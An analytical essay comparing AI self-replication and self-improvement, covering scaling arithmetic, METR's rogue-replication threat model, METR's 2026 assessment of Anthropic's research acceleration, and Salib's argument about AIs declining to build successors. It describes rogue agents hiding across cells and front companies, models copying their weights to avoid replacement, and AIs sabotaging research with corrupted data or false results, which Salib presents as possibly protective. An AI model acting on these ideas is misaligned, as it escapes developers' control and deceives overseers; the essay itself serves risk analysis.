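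Copying adds members to a collective without making any member faster or better at thinking. Improvement can do both. More efficient code might make each agent faster, and a better training method might give it better judgement. A change to the scaffold might also help agents coordinate.

### What a hundred copies add

Suppose N copies of an agent each try a task once, independently, with a probability p of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1% and there are 100 copies, that probability is 63%. (The numbers in this and the following calculations are illustrative.) It is also 63% for 10,000 copies with a 0.01% chance each, because when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p. As long as p stays small, a hundredfold increase in copies therefore raises the probability about as much as a hundredfold increase in p. But if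 p is zero, the probability is zero for any number of copies.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The 1% success rate might mean that the model always succeeds at one task in a hundred and always fails at the rest. In that case, a hundred copies would do no better than one. Different prompts or notes could make the attempts less alike. A person or program also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. An agent that guesses a password correctly finds out at once, but a hundred theories, one of them correct, aren't much use without a way to tell which one it is.

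For longer work such as research, economists often write the output of N workers as N^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, 100 copies do 100 times the work of one. If λ is 0.5, they do 10 times the work, and it takes 10,000 copies to do 100 times as much. The copies spend the rest of their effort duplicating work, waiting and keeping one another informed.

Speed avoids most of these losses. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Groups benefit from members with different knowledge, but a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. However, developers cannot always choose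 speed. According to *From AGI to ASI*, extra computing power can speed up a model's thinking either by making sequential computation faster or by doing more in parallel. Parallel computing does little when each step depends on the one before.

The history of science offers some evidence about λ, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, one participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The participant guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. Taken literally, these figures would put λ near zero, meaning that the extra scientists added almost nothing. But a list of great discoveries includes only so many per decade, however much scientists achieve. Another participant, who did experiments on graphene, argued that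 the easy discoveries had already been made. An early experiment needed little more than a piece of the material and a few wires, while a later one needed a stack of layers assembled almost perfectly. The same participant doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

Copies of an AI system might also coordinate better than scientists do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study in which the success of human groups depended more on how well their members coordinated than on the members' average or highest intelligence. Copies would start with the same knowledge and, in Bostrom's view, could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates. *From AGI to ASI* adds that near-identical instances could share averaged gradient updates, the weight adjustments that training calculates from experience,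 so that each instance would learn from what all the others had done. This is one reason the paper concludes that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies a similar argument to AI systems trained only to imitate people, which one might expect to stay at a human level. Such a system could draw on more knowledge than any one person has, and millions of instances could exchange information much faster than people can talk or write. The paper suggests that "self-replication alone may suffice" for such a system to surpass human capabilities. That is plausible for work that divides well, but much of the advantage comes from the broad knowledge and speed each instance already has, which copying multiplies. Instances that share gradient updates are doing more than copying, because the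 updates change their weights.

### Growth with a ceiling and growth without one

Copies can multiply very quickly at first. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number doubles every three days, and 10 million machines could each run one copy. The copies would fill all the machines in about 40 days, and growth would then stop. In practice, growth would slow earlier, as the copies increasingly found machines that were already in use. Ten times as many machines would extend the growth by only about ten days.

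If each round of improvement makes a system 20% more capable, the gains compound with no mathematical limit. If each gain is half the previous one (20%, then 10%, then 5%), capability levels off at about 1.46 times the starting level.

| Rounds of improvement | Ability with a steady 20% gain | Ability if each gain halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.44 |
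| 10 | 6.19 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 38.34 | 1.46 |

After two rounds, an imprecise test could still miss the difference between the two systems. After twenty, the difference would be obvious, but one system would already be 38 times as able as the other by whatever measure the table uses. The table also leaves out time. If each round took twice as long as the last, progress would soon be slow even with a steady 20% gain per round, and physical limits would presumably end the gains at some point.

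Improving a system can also increase the number of copies it could make. A more able agent might break into machines that its predecessors could not, and a more efficient one might run on machines with too little memory for earlier versions.

### When copies help with improvement

In Bostrom's model of growth, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) summarises it, a system's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the "optimization power" applied to it and to how responsive it is to that power. Optimization power is roughly the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, so copies that do AI research add to it. With λ at 0.5, 100 copies provide ten times as much as one, and intelligence rises ten times as fast if responsiveness stays the same. If the system has become ten times less responsive because the easy improvements are gone, progress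 continues at the old rate.

When gains halve each round, extra copies shorten the rounds but don't change the final figure of 1.46. They would change it only if they found improvements that one copy would never find.

Copies and experiments also compete for computing power. If a laboratory has 1,000 processors and each copy of its research agent uses five, a hundred copies leave 500 processors for testing their ideas, and two hundred leave none. Adding copies would start to slow the research well before the laboratory reached two hundred. But if someone halved the number of processors each copy needed, the laboratory could go from a hundred copies to two hundred and still have 500 processors for experiments. The improvement makes room for more copies, which may help to find the next improvement.

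Some work cannot be divided among copies. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, with 90 spent on tasks it could share out and ten on a training run that has to finish before anyone can judge the result. A hundred copies would complete the project in 10.9 days, and a million would still need slightly more than ten. One better researcher, however, might find a way to shorten the training run.

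A company's own data centre is a much better place for copies to do research than scattered hacked computers, because it gives them fast connections, experimental results and large blocks of processors for training. Copies running on hacked computers may have plenty of labour but few ways to use it on a large model.

*Superintelligence 5* discusses why companies, which already outperform individuals at many tasks, have not improved themselves explosively. The arguments for an intelligence explosion are not explicitly about software, so they seem to apply to companies too. One likely difference is that a company can hire more researchers but cannot duplicate its best one overnight or edit that person's brain. An AI developer could do the equivalent of both, which is a reason to take copying seriously as an aid to improvement. It is still uncertain how much copying would help, because improvement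 could slow for the same reasons it does in companies.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

In METR's "rogue replication" threat model, published in November 2024, AI agents outside human control earn or steal money, use it to obtain computing power, and run more copies of themselves. They spread across hidden sites so that the authorities cannot find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to such a population becoming very large. The agents need to be competent at business, fraud or computer administration, but they do not have to do research or become more intelligent as they spread.

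In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, published in May, Segerie (2024) had argued for a treaty against the proliferation of such agents. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles without human help. Segerie described a break-even point at which an agent can pay for its own survival. If a cloud processor costs $1 an hour, the agent must reliably earn at least that much, and it can spend anything more on copies. He expected the number of agents to level off eventually, but compared the result to an endemic virus. Agents could lie dormant on personal computers, and people could download the model and start it again. Shutting down the internet to remove them would disrupt the supplies cities depend on.

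An agent that earned little more than its running costs would multiply slowly. If it earned $1.20 an hour, paid $1 an hour for its own processor, and had to save $720 to rent a second one for 30 days, a copy would take 150 days. Companies that ran the same model legally could offer the same service, and competition would push its price towards the cost of the computing. If the agent's earnings fell to $1.05 an hour, a copy would take 600 days. Theft would be faster but would give the police a reason to look for the agents.

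Hiding in many places would make the agents hard to eliminate. Shops and cloud services in many countries sell suitable processors with few checks, and agents could pay people to buy them or set up front companies. If a population is divided into 100 separate cells, each with a 5% chance of escaping detection, the formula used earlier gives a chance of more than 99% that at least one survives. The calculation again assumes that each cell's chance of escape is independent of the others'. That assumption is weak because the cells would run the same model and might have the same habits, so investigators who learned to recognise one could use that knowledge to find the others.

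Critics of this scenario reply that surviving would not be enough for rogue agents to cause a catastrophe. The agents would have to keep hiding, which would get harder as their spending grew. To remain dangerous, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, despite having far less computing power. Meanwhile, those companies would be giving millions of other instances access to important work, including AI research. On this view, rogue copies of a moderately capable model would be something like organised crime, a harmful and persistent problem that humanity could survive.

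Segerie partly agrees, since he does not necessarily expect the first agents capable of ARA to kill everyone, but he is more afraid of the next generation. He gives a 60% probability that agents able to adapt fully, even altering themselves to avoid detection, would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

The rogue agents might be able to keep pace by using other people's improvements, without doing the research themselves. They could steal a newer model, or wait for a company to release one with open weights, then move their notes and tools over to it. This is the best answer to the claim that they would fall behind, but it is weaker if the strongest models stay closed and well guarded.

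Rogue copies could also undermine a pause in AI development. Governments could send inspectors to a few large companies, but hidden agents would go on working. The critics answer that governments strong enough to enforce a pause could also keep rogue agents from getting processors. That would probably prevent the agents from building anything large, but it might not remove those already running on ordinary hardware, which could still make a pause riskier and harder to maintain.

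### A smarter system that stays where it is

Others regard improvement as the main danger. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains. A system that surpassed people at strategy, science and persuasion might gain a similar advantage over them. It would not have to spread first, because its owner would already have connected it to email, software and perhaps laboratories, and people would be asking for its advice.

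Restricting hardware is an obvious defence against a growing population of copies but a weaker one against a smarter system. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* points out that an AI system whose hardware limited it to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Greater intelligence can also achieve what more copies can't. If today's agents have no chance of, say, designing a weapon that defeats every countermeasure, then by the probability formula a million copies have no chance either, but an improvement that raised each agent's chance to 1% would matter a great deal.

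The obvious reply is that people can switch off a system that runs in only one building, however intelligent it is, unless it stops them or persuades them not to. Those who worry about self-improvement answer that a very intelligent system would be good at both. It might not have to try if a company or government depended on it and saw no reason to turn it off. People would then lose control through their own decisions, although a backup copy elsewhere would still help protect the system if they changed their minds.

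Another objection is that self-improvement may not go far enough to produce a system much smarter than people. The two columns of the table begin the same way, and nobody knows which is closer to the future of AI research. If gains shrink quickly, no system will far surpass humans, and the realistic danger will come from large numbers of systems roughly as able as people. This is a good argument against treating an intelligence explosion as certain, but it does not show that copying alone would be catastrophic, because many human-level agents would still face billions of people, who control the power stations and the police.

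That last comparison could change if people handed over much of that control, or if the agents worked together far better than human groups do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is right that a collective could become superhuman even if no single instance did. How dangerous the collective would be depends on the task. Many copies could send convincing fraudulent messages to every employee of a bank at once, since each message is a separate job. But they might do no better than a single copy at seeing why a plan to seize a country would fail.

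### The two together

Some researchers think that copying or improvement alone would be manageable but that the combination would be a grave danger. They reason that copying would let a population survive long enough to improve, and improvement would turn a nuisance into something people could not stop. Segerie expects selection to favour agents that avoid shutdown, since they would leave more copies. Over many generations, the agents' goals might shift towards self-preservation. As an example of such selection, he mentions a simulation in which evolving programs learned to play dead to avoid elimination. Even when copies vary, selection is slow compared with deliberate design, but agents that rewrote themselves could speed it up by choosing their changes.

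People who take this view can use replication tests as a safety check. An agent that cannot rent a server, set itself up there and avoid detection probably cannot do anything much worse on its own in the outside world. If it can do all three, even a moderate ability to train successors becomes more worrying. The check is incomplete, because an agent that cannot do these things may still do damage inside its developer's company, where people have given it access to code and computers.

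People could supply either the many copies or the greater intelligence. Once a company has a much smarter model, customers will want to use it, and the company will run millions of instances for them. The model then has the advantages of numbers without having copied itself. Or researchers might produce a very capable model by ordinary methods, and it might then escape and spread without having improved itself. A defence that waited for one AI system to show both self-replication and self-improvement could miss either route.

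For a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, the argument that improvement matters more than copying is stronger. Present-day agents have no chance of causing one, however many copies there are, so someone or something would have to produce a more capable system. Human researchers could do that through ordinary research, without any self-improvement by AI. Copying matters more for whether people could recover from a failure. It could also cause a lesser disaster without further progress in AI, for example if a worm disabled hospitals or payment systems faster than engineers could repair them.

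This also makes the danger from a given population of copies hard to judge in advance. Suppose a few thousand agents are hiding on rented servers and funding themselves through petty fraud. Police might reasonably give them low priority as long as the agents keep their original model. But if a far more capable open-weight model came out two years later, the agents could install it within days and become a much more serious threat.

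## AI systems that help build their successors

The more capable open-weight model in that example would have to come from someone's research, and AI systems now do a growing share of such research. Copying and improvement are most alike in this case, because one system helps produce a better one.

### Von Neumann's constructor and Good's designer

In lectures from the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make something at least as complicated as itself. Living things have become more complex over time, but machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, which suggests that any line of machines would degenerate. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity below which an automaton can build only simpler automata, and above which it can build others that equal or exceed it. He admitted that he had no exact measure of complexity.

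Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine had one component that could build anything from a written description, another that copied descriptions, and a third that controlled the first two. When it received a description of itself, it built a duplicate and gave it a copy of the description, so that the duplicate could reproduce too. If the description also covered another device, the offspring included that device and passed on its description.

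One machine can therefore both copy itself and build a better machine, which is the best theoretical reason for treating copying and improvement together. But the machine does not write the description it builds from, so its offspring surpass it only if somebody supplies a better description or a random change improves the existing one.

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument does not involve machines copying themselves.

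Self-replication and self-improvement are more separate in present-day AI than in von Neumann's machine. A model's weights file serves as the description for a copy, but the weights of a better model do not exist until training produces them. A system that helps build its successor works on the data, training code and tests, and the result is known only after training.

### Competing definitions

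In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected the terms that 28 publications, starting with Good's, have used for this process and its consequences. Most writers coined a term that nobody else adopted. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is one of the few that caught on, but its meaning changed as it spread.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2007 for a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Anthropic's essay of June 2026 instead reserves the term for an AI system that builds its own successor with full autonomy. Later that month, Anthropic's Jack Clark called this the "maximalist" version and added a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories begin to see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. People can still do much of the work in that version.

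Cunningham also includes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who separate replication from improvement more clearly than most writers on AI safety. In their 2023 paper, machines "self-replicate" when production is fully automatic, so that machines make more machines, and "self-improve" when research is automatic too. They expect self-replication alone to raise economic growth dramatically, and think self-improvement would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Their claim is about economic growth, which depends heavily on the number of factories and machines, and it has little to do with a model copying its weights to a rented server.

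| Definition | What gets better | Who does the work | Must progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | The system itself | The system itself | Not by definition, though he expected it |
| Anthropic's, or Clark's "maximalist" version | A successor | An AI system alone | No |
| Clark's "prosaic" version | The laboratories' productivity | People and AI together | Yes |
| Trammell and Korinek's "self-improve" | Technology in general | Machines alone | They expect it to, but not by definition |

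Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to extending the term to automated AI research. When Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement in 2008, he meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. If such a system detected that its working memory was too small for research, it could locate that memory and enlarge it directly. A present-day model might detect the same weakness but could not identify which of its billions of weights to alter. It would probably do research much as human researchers do, by selecting data, tuning settings and building better training tasks.

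Lermen thinks the speed of progress depends on whether AI systems edit themselves directly or automate AI research. A system that understood itself could go through many rounds of improvement quickly, which is why Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid take-off almost certain. Automated research has slower steps and can go wrong in ways that direct editing might avoid. For instance, a new model may learn to cheat on training tasks that its less capable predecessor designed. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development greatly and, by default, to end in people losing control.

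People online sometimes call these two kinds of RSI "hard" and "easy". In the hard kind, a system redesigns itself and keeps all its memories and goals. In the easy kind, AI systems replace human researchers and train each new model from scratch. Others answer that there is a continuum between today's practice and full automation, and people's share of the work can indeed fall gradually. But editing a system still differs from training another one, and this difference matters for whether the new system has the old one's goals.

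### More code and a larger share of the work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own research. It reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mainly because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

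Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much the increase raised researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). Assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, he found that output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. He offers this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

How much extra code raises a researcher's output depends heavily on the assumptions. In a simple model, output is C^s × W^(1−s), where C is the amount of code, W is all other work, and s is the importance of coding. If W stays the same, eight times the code doubles output when s is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 when s is one half. If eight lines of the new code do the work of four old ones, those multipliers drop to 1.6 and 2.

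In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude led a quarter of the projects but everyone was waiting for a training run to finish, the next model would not arrive any sooner.

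### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR then assessed Anthropic's progress by studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and by holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The critic Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), calls the assessment "commissioned" by Anthropic, but this is somewhat misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that Anthropic invited METR, which accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

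METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had gained on this index an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

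The estimate is sensitive to the choice of models. When METR included other developers' models, it got a speed-up of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger than they were. The estimate also relies on three models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

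METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

On the simplest reading, that means the company is progressing at twice the old rate with AI help and would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without it, so taking the AI away would slow research by 40%. Taking the people away would presumably stop it, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI could not yet build its own successor. On these figures, Anthropic had not reached what Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed calling "parity", the point at which losing the AI systems would hurt more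 than losing the people.

Employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but said their work was worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. Also that month, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Even if the employees were right, a company whose staff did 12 times as much might not progress 12 times as fast, since their experiments would still compete for the same processors.

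The assessment's greatest weakness is that outsiders cannot properly check it. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the drawback of the redactions but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if the acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80% figure.

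None of this required a model to copy itself. Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled, and making it impossible for them to copy their weights elsewhere would not have slowed the research. The number of running instances does affect the pace of research. One of the definitions Cunningham collected describes an AI company that could replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. But the company would start those instances itself, so a test of whether they could break into a server and install themselves would not measure how soon the next model would arrive.

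### One doubling or many

A company can double its rate of progress without entering a recursive process. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and gained 20 in the past year. Those figures alone don't show whether the process is recursive. If a single improvement in working methods caused the increase, the models will gain another 60 points over the next three years. If better models keep speeding up the research, so that the annual gain doubles each year, they will gain 40, 80 and 160 points, or 280 in all.

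The index began rising faster in October 2025, which by itself fits both cases. METR's other findings favour the second. AI's contribution was growing, and employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months, after they switched to a more capable internal model. METR also found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

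Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that research will not become harder as fast as the researchers become better. However, earlier forecasts proved too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

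Cunningham and colleagues judged in September, two months before METR published, that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's findings do not contradict this, because a loop can double the pace of research and still need people to choose the problems and notice when a line of work has failed. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the gain might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones.

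Salvaggio gives this limitation more weight. Developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, so one would expect rapid gains on similar tests. He cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished human papers and had to design the studies, run them and interpret the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents did the engineering well, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. Salvaggio thinks running more instances would not have helped much, because instances with the same training tend to produce the same ideas.

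This is a serious objection to the claim that full automation is months away. It is a weaker objection to METR's main finding, because research still goes faster when a person supplies the judgement and the agents do the engineering. The experiment was also small and used older models than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. The most important question the redactions leave open is probably whether the newest models are any better at choosing research questions.

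Anthropic promised that, from the end of November, it would wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety and that nobody outside can see whether it keeps the promise. This kind of rule restricts only the building of successors, so it would not stop a model from copying itself during the 14 days.

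### The goals of a copy and of a successor

An exact copy starts with whatever goals the original had because it has the same weights, but a successor acquires its goals in its own training and may end up with different ones. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AI systems able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, without claiming that it has feelings.

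In the usual argument for AI risk, self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would pursue it. Salib accepts the argument's other premises, which are that a very capable system can have any goal, that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, and that people do not know how to ensure a system has the goals they intend. These premises explain why people should be wary of building a system more capable than themselves. Salib argues that they apply equally to an AI system considering whether to build a system more capable than itself.

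He imagines a system, AI1, that was trained to make paper clips and could build a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 the same goal, but each counts only the clips it makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor for the same steel. Even if they share one measure of success, computed by the same running code, they may still end up with different goals, because a system does not always learn the goal that its training rewards. AI1 may have come to value bending metal into clips because bending earned the reward. AI2 might discover that casting clips in a mould is quicker and come to value casting. It would make more clips than AI1, but by AI1's values it would be wasting metal.

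Such mismatches do happen in practice. Salib describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. The program learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves, so when the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys were useless.

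A system that retrained its own weights would face the same problem, because the training could change its goals. This is a reason to doubt that self-modification is safe for a system's goals simply because there is no separate successor. To protect its goals, the system would have to find them among its weights and carry them over intact, which nobody can currently do. Lermen similarly distinguishes a system that understood its own workings, which might be able to preserve its goals, from automated researchers, which would have the same difficulty controlling their successors as people do. But Lermen expects the research to continue and the goals to drift from one generation to the next, whereas Salib expects a system that foresaw the drift to stop.

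### The order in which abilities appear

Whether a system would stop depends on what else it can do. Salib considers three abilities, which could appear in any of six orders: improving itself, recognising that an improved system might have conflicting goals, and aligning an improved system, which means making sure it keeps the goals of the system that built it.

| Order of abilities | What the system would do | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
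|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improve at first, then pause | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improve without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Wait until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improve as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improve as soon as it can | High |

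He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually come first. To recognise the risk, a system only needs to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Most people can follow this argument, and so could GPT-4. Improving AI takes the same understanding plus expertise that few people have. Because nobody has solved alignment, a system of roughly human ability would decline to improve itself until it had solved the problem, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment first.

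Salib is less worried about the dangerous orders than the table suggests. In the last three, the system learns to align a successor before it learns to improve itself. Salib argues that this is likely only if alignment is easier than improvement, in which case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve alignment soon too. This argument assumes that alignment is a single problem that is equally hard for everyone. Passing on its own goals might be easier for an AI system than instilling human goals is for people. For example, the system could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself and watch how their behaviour changed.

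### When the developer gives the order

Copies do not preserve goals perfectly either. Salib notes that if a system's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy is a rival from the start. Such a system might therefore hesitate to copy itself, as well as to build a successor. Salib thinks self-referential goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Large groups of identical agents may also behave in ways none of them intended, as companies and governments do, and agents with the same weights can gather different notes and receive different instructions. For goals that are not self-referential, copying is still less of a risk than building a successor, because a copy at least starts with the original's goal, which a successor may never have had.

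A much bigger problem for the argument is that the AI system may not decide whether its successor gets built. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib discusses his paper and acknowledges that the leading laboratories are deliberately building models to be good at improving AI. An employee can tell Claude to speed up a training program without asking whether it wants a successor. If Claude complies, it helps build one whether or not its own goals would survive. The paper also acknowledges that people might improve AI using systems that are unaware of their own goals. It calls this a serious danger but sets it aside because such systems fall outside the argument it addresses.

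Events since 2024 fit the first part of Salib's theory better than the second. As he predicted, models could explain the risk before they were much use in AI research. But they now help with a large part of that research, and progress at Anthropic has sped up. This does not refute him, since he predicted a plateau only if the systems had a say, and they cannot yet build a successor alone. Still, anyone relying on AI reluctance as a safeguard would have to explain why it should appear later, when developers are training models to be useful for this work.

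The safeguard would also be temporary if a system could solve alignment. A system that paused would have good reason to work on the problem, and once it could build a successor that kept its goals, it would no longer have a reason to wait. If people had not solved the problem by then, they would face a series of increasingly capable systems that all served the first one's goals. A system might also build a successor before it was sure that its goals would be kept, if it expected a rival laboratory to replace it anyway. Its choice would then be between a successor it had influenced and one it had not. This may be worse for people, because the system would have a motive to shape the next model's training without telling them.

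Salib considers whether AI systems could jointly refrain from building more capable ones, and thinks they might cooperate better than people do because there would be few of them at first, they might be able to inspect one another's code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. They might even stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting research data, adding bugs or producing false results. He presents this as a way people might be saved from their own inventions. A developer would see it as sabotage, and a system able to do it undetected would already be largely out of control.

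The same motive could lead a system to copy itself. Developers usually retire a model once they have a better one, so a system that acts to protect its goals has reason to obstruct its successor and to keep a copy of itself running elsewhere. In the experiments that Palisade's researchers cited, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. By Salib's reasoning, such an attempt would be a sign that the model was avoiding improvement. A developer who discovered one should look for any copy and check whether the model had tampered with the data and code for its replacement.

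## Agents that rewrite their memory, prompts, code or weights

A model that helps build its successor stays the same, but agents can also change themselves between jobs, in ways that range from adding a line to a notes file to retraining their own weights. The Beijing clause and the Global Call both refer to systems that improve themselves, but neither specifies which part changes. Whether copies inherit a change, and whether people can undo it, depends on which part it is.

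### Five layers

An agent has four layers that it might change, and the process that trains its model is a fifth.

| Layer | How long a change lasts | Do copies get it? | How to undo it | How it can raise ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Until someone deletes the entry | Only if they receive the notes | Delete the entry | Keeps facts and lessons from earlier work |
| Prompts | One task, or longer if the agent saves the new text | Yes, if they start with the new text | Restore the old text | Gets better work out of the same model |
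| Tools and scaffold code | Until the next edit | Yes, if they run the new code | Restore an earlier version | Gives the model new tools, or tools that fail less often |
| Weights | Until further training | Yes, if they use the new file | Load the old file, if someone kept it | Adds knowledge and skill to the model itself |
| Training process | For every model trained with it | No, only newly trained models benefit | Restore the old process and retire the models it produced | Produces better models, or produces them faster |

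A copy made from the weights file alone has none of the changes described in the first three rows. In Anthropic's household-device experiment, later copies did better because they had the notes of earlier ones. A copy without the notes would presumably have started from the beginning.

People can also inspect and correct some layers more easily than others. An engineer can read a new prompt and delete one bad sentence, but cannot reliably pick out the weights that carry a particular lesson. Going back to an older weights file loses everything the model has learned since. Retraining can also make a model forget earlier skills. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, mentions continual learning, a line of research that tries to limit such forgetting.

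Lessons can move from one layer to another, such as from memory to weights. Once a lesson has reached the weights, deleting the original note no longer removes it. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, researchers behind the Chinese model MiniMax 2.7 reported that it could update its memory and build skills while running training experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning.

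### Stored lessons and skills

EmbodiedEvo is the closest recent example of an agent that only accumulates memory. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, alongside a system of their own. The agent practises each robot-control task in one scene and saves reusable skills and lessons. Its developers then freeze the saved material and test the agent on new scenes. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the reasoning model, the material raised the success rate from 8.50% to 30.17%. Two other models given the same material improved by 8.86 and 5.50 percentage points, so some of the gain came from the material itself and some depended on the model using it.

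This is a large gain, measured in a single before-and-after comparison. The developers froze the notes before the test, so the result doesn't show whether more practice would have kept helping, or whether the lessons made the agent better at learning new ones.

Bai and colleagues built Skill-RSI, a system in which a strong model writes a program for a robot task, runs it in simulation and repairs it. The researchers then freeze the program, and it has to pass an exam on layouts they draw afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced seven such programs, which covered four of the seven tasks. Five were first drafts that needed no repair.

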